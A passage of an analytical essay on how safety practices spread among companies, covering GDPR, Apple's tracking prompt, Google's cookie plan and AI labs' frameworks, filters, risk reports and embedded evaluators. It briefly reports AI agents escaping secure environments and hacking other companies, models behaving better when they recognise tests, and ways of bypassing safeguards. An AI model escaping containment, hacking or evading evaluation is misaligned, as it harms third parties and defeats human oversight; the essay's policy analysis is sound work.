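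A study by Adrian Dabrowski and colleagues, which Frankenreiter cites, found that even here many websites treat EU visitors differently when they place cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser. The two results are compatible, because checking a visitor's location before placing a cookie is easier than keeping two versions of a site with different suppliers. Frankenreiter's study could not have detected such changes unless a privacy policy mentioned them, so it probably understates how far the GDPR reached.

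### Apple makes a rule for everyone else's apps

Unlike these companies, Apple can make other companies adopt its standard, because it controls the iPhone's operating system and the store that supplies its apps.

Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a random number that apps can read. If a game and a shopping app both send this number to the same advertising company, the company can tell that one person uses both. Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency has required apps to ask users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refuses, the app cannot read the number. Early figures suggested that 60 to 95 percent of users refused.

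In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) compared two versions of each of 1,759 apps from the British App Store, one from before the new rules and one updated since. They searched the code for tracking libraries, ready-made software that collects data for another company. They also opened each app on a phone for 30 seconds, without touching it, and recorded what it sent.

| | Before | After |
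|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the advertising identifier | 26% | 0% |
| Average number of tracking libraries in an app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average number of tracking domains an app contacted | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the model of the phone | 60% | 75% |

The researchers refused tracking on the phone that ran the new versions and allowed it on the phone that ran the old ones. The fall to zero therefore shows that refusing works, but it does not measure how much tracking fell among all users, some of whom agree to it. Some developers did stop using the identifier altogether. About half of the apps still contained the code needed to read it, but only a quarter declared that they might ask for permission.

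EU and British law already required apps to get consent before tracking people, and many apps had ignored it. Kollnig and colleagues find it worrying that changes by one company, Apple, seem to have done more for privacy in apps than years of work by regulators. A regulator has to discover and prove that an app read the identifier without consent, whereas Apple's phones withhold the identifier unless the user consents. Firms usually decide whether to copy a precaution by weighing the gains against the losses, but that calculation hardly matters here because the app cannot take the data and risk the fine.

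### Where the phone cannot enforce the rule

Apple has much less power over what happens on other companies' computers. An app can send a phone's model, language and software version to a server, which combines them into a "fingerprint" that may be distinctive enough to recognise the phone again. Apple forbids this, but it cannot tell from the phone what the server does with the details.

Kollnig and colleagues found nine apps that obtained a shared identifier in this way from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers told Apple in November 2021, and Apple promised to investigate. When they checked again in February 2022, some apps were still fetching the identifier, and others were contacting a new address with an extra layer of encryption that hid what they sent. The researchers did not see this in a small test on newer iPhone software, so Apple may have fixed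 the problem there. More than nine apps may have been involved, because an outside test can find only the fingerprinting that companies have failed to hide.

They still expect the rule to hurt small data brokers, because a fingerprint is less reliable than a permanent number. Large companies have better alternatives. For instance, Google and Facebook can recognise people who sign in to an app with a Google or Facebook account.

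Apple also introduced privacy labels, on which developers declare what data their apps collect. Of the updated apps in the study, 22 percent claimed to collect none. Four fifths of those contained at least one tracking library, and 69 percent contacted a known tracking company as soon as they opened. Many developers may not have known what their libraries did. Even so, Apple introduced both privacy measures for the same apps at about the same time, and the one the phone enforced worked far better than the labels, which relied on developers' word. The chemical industry's code similarly relied on its members' word.

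### A rule that spared its author

Apple defines tracking as linking data from an app with data from *other companies'* apps, websites or records for advertising, so it does not count as tracking when Apple uses what people do in its own App Store to choose which advertisements to show them there. Kollnig and colleagues found that iPhones sent Apple several identifiers that other developers cannot get, including the phone's serial number. They cite reports that Apple's share of advertising on iPhones tripled after the rule took effect. They also cite a Financial Times estimate that leading technology companies would lose about $10 billion, though the newspaper later reported that the effect was smaller than companies had feared.

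European competition authorities objected to this difference in treatment. France's authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy's fined it more than €98 million that December. Both accepted that Apple may protect privacy but criticised how it did so, in particular because other companies had to ask users for consent twice, once for Apple and once to satisfy the law.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, said in February 2025 that Apple's conduct might amount to unequal treatment and self-preferencing. It closed the case in August 2026 by making Apple's promises binding for seven years. Apple must remove the word "tracking" and a warning hand symbol from the prompt that other companies' apps show, and app publishers get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt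 in Germany* (2026). Reuters' *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026) reports that Apple must make the changes within four months of receiving the decision and that a trustee will monitor them. Rechsteiner's *Apple ändert App-Tracking-Abfrage nach Druck des deutschen Bundeskartellamts* (2026) reports that the new prompts will also appear in other European countries and that Apple still considers its original rules lawful.

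ZAW (2026), the German advertising industry association, welcomed the finding that Apple had impeded others and favoured its own advertising, and said it gave companies a substantial basis for claiming damages. Users may fare less well. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects longer and more complicated consent requests. Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, argues that the decision weakens a warning that had protected people fairly well.

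Apple made its rule easy to attack by sparing its own advertising business. The settlement could have equalized treatment by putting a stern warning on Apple's own prompts, but it softened everyone else's instead. If Apple had held itself to the same prompt from the beginning, its competitors would have had a much weaker case, and iPhone users might have kept the warning. Apple wrote its rule alone, so nobody checked it for self-interest until after it took effect, whereas DuPont needed governments to write the rule on CFCs, and they added a tax it did not want.

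### Google gives up on its cookie plan

Google had similar power over the web through Chrome, the most widely used browser. In January 2020 it announced that Chrome would drop third-party cookies within two years. These cookies belong to a company other than the one whose site a person is visiting, and an advertising company with cookies on thousands of sites can follow the same browser from one to the next. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox had already begun to block third-party cookies by default.

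Google wanted to build a replacement for cookies before ending them. Its Privacy Sandbox tools would have kept more of a person's browsing history on their device and told advertisers only, for example, that the person was interested in travel. Google postponed the end of cookies to 2023, then 2024, then 2025. In July 2024 it abandoned the plan and said it would instead let users choose whether to allow cookies. In April 2025 it dropped its planned new prompt for that choice, and in October 2025 it retired most of the Sandbox tools, few of which were widely used.

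Competitors' behaviour led Google to announce the change but not to carry it out. Google mostly sells advertising, so blocking tracking in its browser would have threatened its own income and that of the websites that carry its advertisements. Apple mostly sells devices, and could advertise the iPhone's privacy to buyers while other companies bore most of the cost.

Competition law also made the change harder for Google. Other advertising companies feared that without third-party cookies they would depend on Google, which would still know what people did on its search engine and on YouTube. In 2022 Britain's competition authority accepted binding promises from Google on the design of the replacement and on not favouring its own business. Google faced these objections before it acted and Apple faced them afterwards, which probably explains some of Google's delay. But in 2025 Google chose not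 to offer users a simple prompt, which a company that badly wanted to end third-party cookies could have done.

Apple's rule did not spread to its main rival in phones either. Google planned an Android version of the Privacy Sandbox but retired that too, and some advertisers moved their spending from iPhones to Android. Apple could impose its standard on companies that depended on its platform, including advertising competitors such as Facebook, but not on a company with its own platform.

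### If European law relaxes

The European Commission has proposed loosening the GDPR. In May 2025 it proposed exempting many companies with fewer than 750 employees from keeping detailed records of how they use data. A larger package in November 2025, the Digital Omnibus, would narrow what counts as personal data, make it easier to train AI on such data without consent, and reduce the number of data breaches that companies must report to regulators.

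If Europe loosened its data protection law, researchers could learn why companies with a single worldwide policy have kept it. Companies that went on giving Europeans the old protections must have had another reason to keep the standard, such as their reputation or the difficulty of rebuilding their systems, while rewrites within months would show that the law had been the reason. Researchers could repeat Frankenreiter's method, using weekly copies of each policy from before and after the change.

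Airbnb's American policy of April 2018 let any user ask the company to erase their personal information. By January 2019, the policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". The GDPR had not changed in those nine months, but it had never required Airbnb to offer deletion to Americans, so the company could withdraw the offer. Loosening the GDPR would put Europeans in the same position for whatever it stopped covering.

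Companies would probably keep the tools they have built, such as Microsoft's dashboard, because closing them would save little and people would notice. They would be more likely to drop limits on how they use data, because those limits reduce their income every year and customers can hardly see them. Dating sites might keep both the tools and the limits.

Apple's prompt would remain if the GDPR were loosened, because Apple's rules, not the EU's, make the phone withhold the identifier. App developers might then need Apple's permission for tracking that the law allowed without consent. They would have even more reason to complain about Apple to the competition authorities, and Apple could no longer reply that it requires only what the law does.

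## AI companies: which safety practices spread, and how fast

AI companies have been copying one another's safety practices for about three years, and some practices have spread much faster than Volvo's seat belt did in the United States. The table gives dates for five of these practices.

| Practice | Who began | Who followed | How far it has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI after 3 months, Google DeepMind after 8, Meta after 17; twelve companies in all by December 2025 | Widely in writing, less in practice |
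| Filters against help with biological weapons | OpenAI, April 2025, and Anthropic, May 2025 | Some other companies, with weaker results | In practice, unevenly |
| Regular company-wide risk reports | Anthropic, February 2026, after pilots in 2025 | No clear follower | In practice at one company |
| Restricted release of models with strong cyber abilities | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI within about three months, at the government's request | In practice, for short periods |
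| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, pledged September 2026, began October | OpenAI pledged the same month and named four assessors in November | Promised at two companies, partly carried out |

None of the five has yet produced a measured fall in harm. Nobody has carried out a mass attack with an AI-designed weapon, so there is no accident rate to compare, whereas there was one for chemical plants. The leaders' record on smaller harms is poor. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that in the summer of 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Both companies had published frameworks years earlier.

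### Frameworks and the summit deadline

Amodei's claim that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months fits OpenAI, which published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It fits Google DeepMind less well, whose framework came out in May 2024, and it does not fit Meta, which took until February 2025. Announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) claims more narrowly that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and counts this as a success.

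Even those two may not have been following Anthropic. METR introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023, before any company had one, and encouraged developers to adopt it. That May, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had written a joint paper on testing models for extreme risks. OpenAI announced a team to prepare for such risks in October, a month after Anthropic's policy appeared, which left little time to copy it. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November.

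Government summits seem to have determined when the later companies published their safety frameworks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind had published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened. Meta published a week before the Paris summit, and Microsoft and Amazon did so at about the same time. Meta's wait until the deadline suggests that Anthropic's example was not enough on its own. But the example probably shaped what the companies wrote, because governments asked for a kind of document that METR had proposed and Anthropic had shown to be practical.

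Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to twenty, but METR found frameworks from only twelve companies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline at the Paris summit.

The twelve documents also differ widely, so the count overstates how far Anthropic's standard has spread. Only seven say that the company will try to draw out a model's full abilities when it tests for dangerous ones, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include. Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, rather than the catastrophes that Anthropic wrote its policy to prevent.

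### Filters on questions about weapons

A framework starts to cost money when a model approaches one of its thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check the user's request and the model's answer and block dangerous content. Anthropic says some other companies have since built similar classifiers to guard against biological weapons.

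It is hard to say who led here. Anthropic had published research on its classifiers that winter, but OpenAI launched its o3 model in April 2025 with a monitor that did a similar job, a month before Anthropic's safeguards went live. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that the safety research group FAR.AI tested OpenAI's later model, GPT-5, and found it better protected than o3 against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. The two companies may have influenced each other, or both may have responded to the same test results, since their models were reaching similar abilities in the same months.

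Other companies have adopted weaker versions. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the estimated cost of reliably bypassing a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold in July 2026, with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at the strong end and Google's and xAI's at the weak end. A newer Google model did better on a different test, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the AI testing company Gray Swan, which estimates the chance that a single attack gets help with a chemical weapon. In November 2026, the estimate was 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google may be catching up, but these results come from different tests, so they cannot establish a trend.

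Filters also turn away honest customers, which is a large part of *C*, the cost of the precaution. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, regularly tests models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37 percent of the harmless prompts until early November 2026, when the figure rose to about 57 percent. Most of the other scores stayed flat. The change in score alone doesn't show whether Anthropic improved the filter or just loosened it. If Anthropic found a way to block fewer harmless questions without letting more dangerous ones through, its rivals now have a cheaper precaution to copy. If it loosened the filter because customers complained, competition may have weakened the standard a little.

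FAR.AI has also published a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that developers have already built. The US Clean Air Act sets its limits in much the same way. FAR.AI cannot fine anyone, but its standard makes it harder for a company to argue that a missing safeguard is impractical.

### Risk reports that only Anthropic writes

In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on its safeguards against weapons misuse. It followed this with a pilot report that summer on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR published an outside review of the pilot in October. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, and an outside review in certain circumstances.

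The reviews have been more than a formality. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer who sees the private version of a risk report can also find out how much the public version leaves out. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in its public report for August that AI was making its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a true figure above 2 plausible.

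Other companies publish test results when they release a model, but none appears to publish regular, externally reviewed reports on risks across the whole company. The closest equivalent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during those months so that it could assess the risk from AI agents inside the companies.

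This does not fit well with Karnofsky's expectation that rivals will match the parts of good work that outsiders can see. Risk reports are among the most visible safety practices, yet filters spread sooner, even though they are more expensive. One possible reason is that outsiders can test filters themselves and rank named companies on the results. If a company publishes no risk report, outsiders have nothing to rank, and its critics and rivals do not get a list of its weaknesses.

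### Holding back the strongest hackers

Before Anthropic existed, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Restricted release returned in April 2026, when Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public. Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds.

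*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI also restricted its next model, GPT-5.6, offering it at first only to "trusted partners" because the US government asked it to. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. Anthropic's decision on Mythos may have shown officials that a company could restrict a model and survive. But because the government asked for OpenAI's restrictions, they are poor evidence that OpenAI would have copied Anthropic without being asked.

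### Evaluators inside the building

Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. Companies use new models internally long before release, and a badly behaved model could do damage during that time. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in use, and a tester who sees only the model can't assess those. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that testing at the end could not have caught the behaviour behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it arose much earlier in development.

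Embedded evaluators work inside the company they evaluate. Amodei promised them at Anthropic, and just afterward, on 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's. Altman's pledge is the quickest and clearest case in the record of a rival matching a leader, at least in writing.

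Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

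OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people work at OpenAI, with access limited by agreed rules, to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot covering OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and cheating. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and likes the choice of assessors, but says it does not meet the promise.

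He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on 29 September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord therefore explains what OpenAI did in November better than Anthropic's example does, although that example is a good explanation for what Altman said in September.

Other causes existed before either of them. METR's joint exercise with four companies had ended in March. METR and Redwood Research had also spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in how it monitored its agents as of July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress demanded action. OpenAI would therefore have had reasons to let evaluators in even if Amodei had written nothing, though it might have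 taken longer and promised less.

Anthropic's arrangement also has limits. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, starting on 12 August, a month before Amodei's public pledge, and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, unpaid, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny adds that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

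This check would have been especially useful for judging whether a leader's caution is real, because a company's written policies contain little information about how it uses its computing power.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it has. The point about authority is more serious, because an embedded evaluator raises *p*, the chance of exposure, but can penalise the company only with a critical report, parts of which the company can redact. The chemical industry's auditors had a similar problem. METR did at least tell readers that Anthropic had redacted the evidence, and Apollo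 secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work at OpenAI.

### How practice became law

Anthropic published the first framework in 2023. The EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025, California enacted Senate Bill 53 that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. The EU code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic says the principles behind company frameworks, including its own, helped to inform all three. That is plausible, because all three call for a type of document that no company had before 2023.

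Laws requiring AI safety frameworks do not turn the leaders' actual precautions into a minimum for everybody. California lets each developer decide how strict its framework is. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which gives its promises some legal force but also gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic now meets such requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can keep its more ambitious plans in a different document.

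In one respect, the European code goes further than the company practices that inspired it. It requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still want Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

Within weeks of Amodei's essay, the companies that signed the White House Accord pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House set deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided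 what they should check. A common deadline for named companies worked well for emergency braking, but that pledge also included a numerical target.

The Accord is voluntary. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a federal task force to carry out the policy first met in October and commissioned a report on AI's cybersecurity, biological and loss-of-control risks. The public backlash they describe after that summer's incidents probably pushed the White House in the same direction. Amodei wants Congress to go further, and lists embedded evaluators among five principles for a law.

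### The gap between Anthropic and the rest

If Anthropic were raising its rivals' safety standards, the gap between its safety grades and theirs should shrink. About twice a year, the Future of Life Institute has a panel of outside experts grade AI companies on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Eight companies appear in both the winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the summer 2026 edition.

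| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Total without Anthropic | 9.78 | 8.48 | −1.30 |

The gap between Anthropic and the average of the seven others was

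2.67 − (9.78 / 7) = 2.67 − 1.40 = 1.27 in winter 2025

2.66 − (8.48 / 7) = 2.66 − 1.21 = 1.45 in summer 2026

So the gap grew by 0.18 points. The French company Mistral joined the index in the summer with 0.33, the lowest score of all, and including it would have widened the gap further.

xAI and DeepSeek account for 1.07 of the 1.30 points that the seven companies lost. Without those two, the gap barely changes, from 1.15 to 1.19. OpenAI and Google DeepMind stayed roughly where they were relative to Anthropic, Meta got closer, and the bottom of the table fell away. That is a poor result for a race to the top. But six or seven months is a short time, and Anthropic itself did not improve, so there was little new for its rivals to catch up with on this measure.

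The two editions are not strictly comparable. Two of the panel's eight experts left and one joined, and each expert decides how much weight to give the evidence. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use, to its section on current harms. These cannot explain xAI's fall, because xAI already had an F in that section. But xAI, which lost half a point, answered the institute's questionnaire in the winter and not in the summer. Meta, whose score rose, answered only in the summer. The graders may have learned less about xAI, and answering the questionnaire also counts towards the score.

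The institute also campaigns against the unregulated development of AI, and one indicator in its index is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could therefore lose points for disagreeing with the institute's politics. The index mostly measures policies, disclosures and tests, so it is weak evidence of how much harm any company prevents.

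### The companies that did not follow

xAI has a framework with numerical thresholds, so it counts among METR's twelve. Yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about release, and no sign of a meaningful safety team. As with some members of the chemical code, the standard seems to have reached xAI mostly in writing. The White House may have more influence on it than Anthropic has had, since SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is one of the six companies that must hire an auditor by the end of December.

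Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai both signed the Seoul commitments, but by June 2026 neither had published a full framework. Mistral is based in the EU, which regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, but its last place is only weak evidence that law fails to raise standards. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August, so the next few editions will be a much fairer test.

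DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have no published frameworks either. But in the winter edition, the reviewers praised Chinese companies for practices that Chinese rules require or encourage, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. On some of these indicators, they had a stronger baseline than Western companies. Chinese companies appear to respond to their government much as American companies do to theirs. The reviewers complain that Z.ai leaves its plans for extreme risks entirely to official guidance.

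Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, release their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run a copy. This removes some precautions. Anthropic's classifiers work because every request passes through computers that Anthropic or its partners control. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the classifiers and can retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer also cannot withdraw a model after discovering a danger. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a new comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents.

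Few of the pressures in Amodei's account apply to these companies. Recruiting puts little pressure on them, and a customer who picks a free model to run privately has little reason to pay for safeguards against other people's misuse. An open-weight developer would have to give up open release to copy Anthropic's filters, so *C* could be the loss of most of its business model.

Some pressures could still work. The EU can set conditions for any model offered in Europe, wherever it comes from. Cloud companies that host open models could run their own filters, although people who run the models on their own hardware would avoid them. The Chinese government has the most direct power. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

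Developers of open models can also copy precautions taken before release. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a hostile user might achieve. METR reviewed the method. DeepSeek could run the same test and still release its weights, or keep them private if the retrained model proved too dangerous.

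## AI companies: why the leaders loosened their commitments

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause developing and deploying its models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026. By then, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added exceptions to their safety frameworks that let them relax some safeguards if a competitor's were weaker.

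Competition may have pushed the leaders to lower their standards, or they may have been correcting badly written rules. One test is whether a company would have made the same change if it had no rivals. Even a monopolist would want to fix a threshold that nobody can measure, but it would have much less reason to drop a commitment to pause.

### Exceptions for a careless rival

A competitor clause in a safety framework lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival's are weaker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces these clauses through successive versions of the frameworks.

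| Company | First framework | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting the government | October 2024 and May 2025: might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. It would then admit the overall risk and press the US government to act |
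| OpenAI | December 2023: no clause | April 2025: could adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: no clause | February 2025: its use of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. September 2025: without that line, but may lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |

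OpenAI attached the most conditions to loosening its commitments in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove that it has.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon refer less directly to what is already available. Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Each dangerous model that another company releases therefore makes it harder for one of Meta's to reach that threshold.

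When METR introduced the idea of scaling policies in 2023, it recommended an exception because it feared that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. Karnofsky quotes this advice in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company that used the exception would first have to try every other way of reducing the danger, and then admit to its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

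The exception spread about as fast as the frameworks had. Google DeepMind added its clause within four months of Anthropic's broader wording, and OpenAI followed about two months later. The two companies may have copied Anthropic, taken METR's advice or responded to the same competition. But Google DeepMind deleted its broadest sentence seven months later, so the wording has not always become broader.

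Competitor clauses exist because of competition, since a monopolist would have no use for them. They can still be reasonable, because if a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, a second company may protect nobody by refusing.

### What a company would need to know first

Before relaxing a safeguard on these grounds, a company would need to know how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and how the change would affect total risk. Williams and colleagues think each of these is very hard to establish, and they found no framework that explains how a company would establish them.

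Companies struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities. Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published scores, which can come from different tests or overstate what the model can do. If the company overestimates the rival's model, it may lower its own safeguards and become the first to release a dangerous model.

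Rivals' safeguards are even harder to see. Companies keep some of them secret, and two different techniques can protect a model equally well. Outside testers can now compare how easily people get past different companies' filters, but these tests do not measure how well a company guards its model weights. A company comparing itself with a rival also saves money if it concludes that the rival is careless, which may bias its judgement.

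When a leader loosens its safeguards, the effect on total risk depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, total risk stays the same only if attackers already know about a less protected rival model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. An attacker might not know which model is least protected and use the most famous one. Two models with different strengths can also help an attacker more than either one alone.

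Accidents tend to increase with the number of users. Suppose a careful company's chatbot has 300 million users and a careless rival's has 100 million. Each year, bad medical advice seriously harms one in a million users of the careful company's chatbot and five in a million users of the rival's. The careful company then considers weakening its safeguards.

| The careful company's choice | Its users harmed | Rival's users harmed | Total |
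|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its safeguards | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Match the rival, at five in a million | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Stay slightly better, at four in a million | 1,200 | 500 | 1,700 |

If the careful company matches its rival, it can truthfully say that its chatbot is no more dangerous than one already on the market, yet the number of people harmed rises two and a half times. Even if it stays slightly safer than the rival, as OpenAI's clause requires, the number more than doubles. The increase is so large because the careful company has most of the users, so a competitor clause can do the most damage when a market leader uses it.

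The brief applies similar reasoning to everyday accidents and to losing control of a model, which is the kind of catastrophe the companies' frameworks deal with. If one poorly protected model has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2 percent, and the two might make each other more dangerous.

Standards could also fall through a series of small steps. Suppose five companies each relax a safeguard in turn, and each step raises the industry's total risk by 10 percent, which each company considers acceptable. After five steps, total risk is about 1.61 times its original level (1.1⁵), an increase that no company would have approved in a single step.

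One defector could bring standards down faster. If every company compares itself with the least careful developer, that developer sets the standard for the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective would slow the decline, but its clause sets no minimum margin. European transport rules also compare new systems with existing ones, but they keep standards from falling by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art.

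Liability might discourage companies from using these clauses. A company that removes a safeguard it once thought necessary will have trouble arguing in court that it could not have foreseen the harm. Williams and colleagues also point out that in some places, courts would hold several asbestos mines liable for a worker's illness even if precautions at any single mine would not have prevented it. In the inequality, *L* may be higher for a company that drops a precaution than for one that never took it.

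### What version 3.0 changed

On 17 February 2026, Fortune reported that Amodei had admitted Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). A week later, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its scaling policy.

Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language, and with it the implied promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, lists several other changes. For example, Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry protect against theft by hostile governments, and no longer promises to do so alone.

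Anthropic also replaced its next threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and if a model reached it, Anthropic had to make a documented case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. When a model reaches it, Anthropic itself commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its published plans. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed. That estimate uses a different starting point, but it suggests that the new threshold may be near.

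Version 3.0 still contains some promises that do not depend on what rivals do. Anthropic committed to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, including the filters, and it did not lower any safeguard. It also introduced the regular risk reports. If Anthropic relies on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and a separate trust must approve the report.

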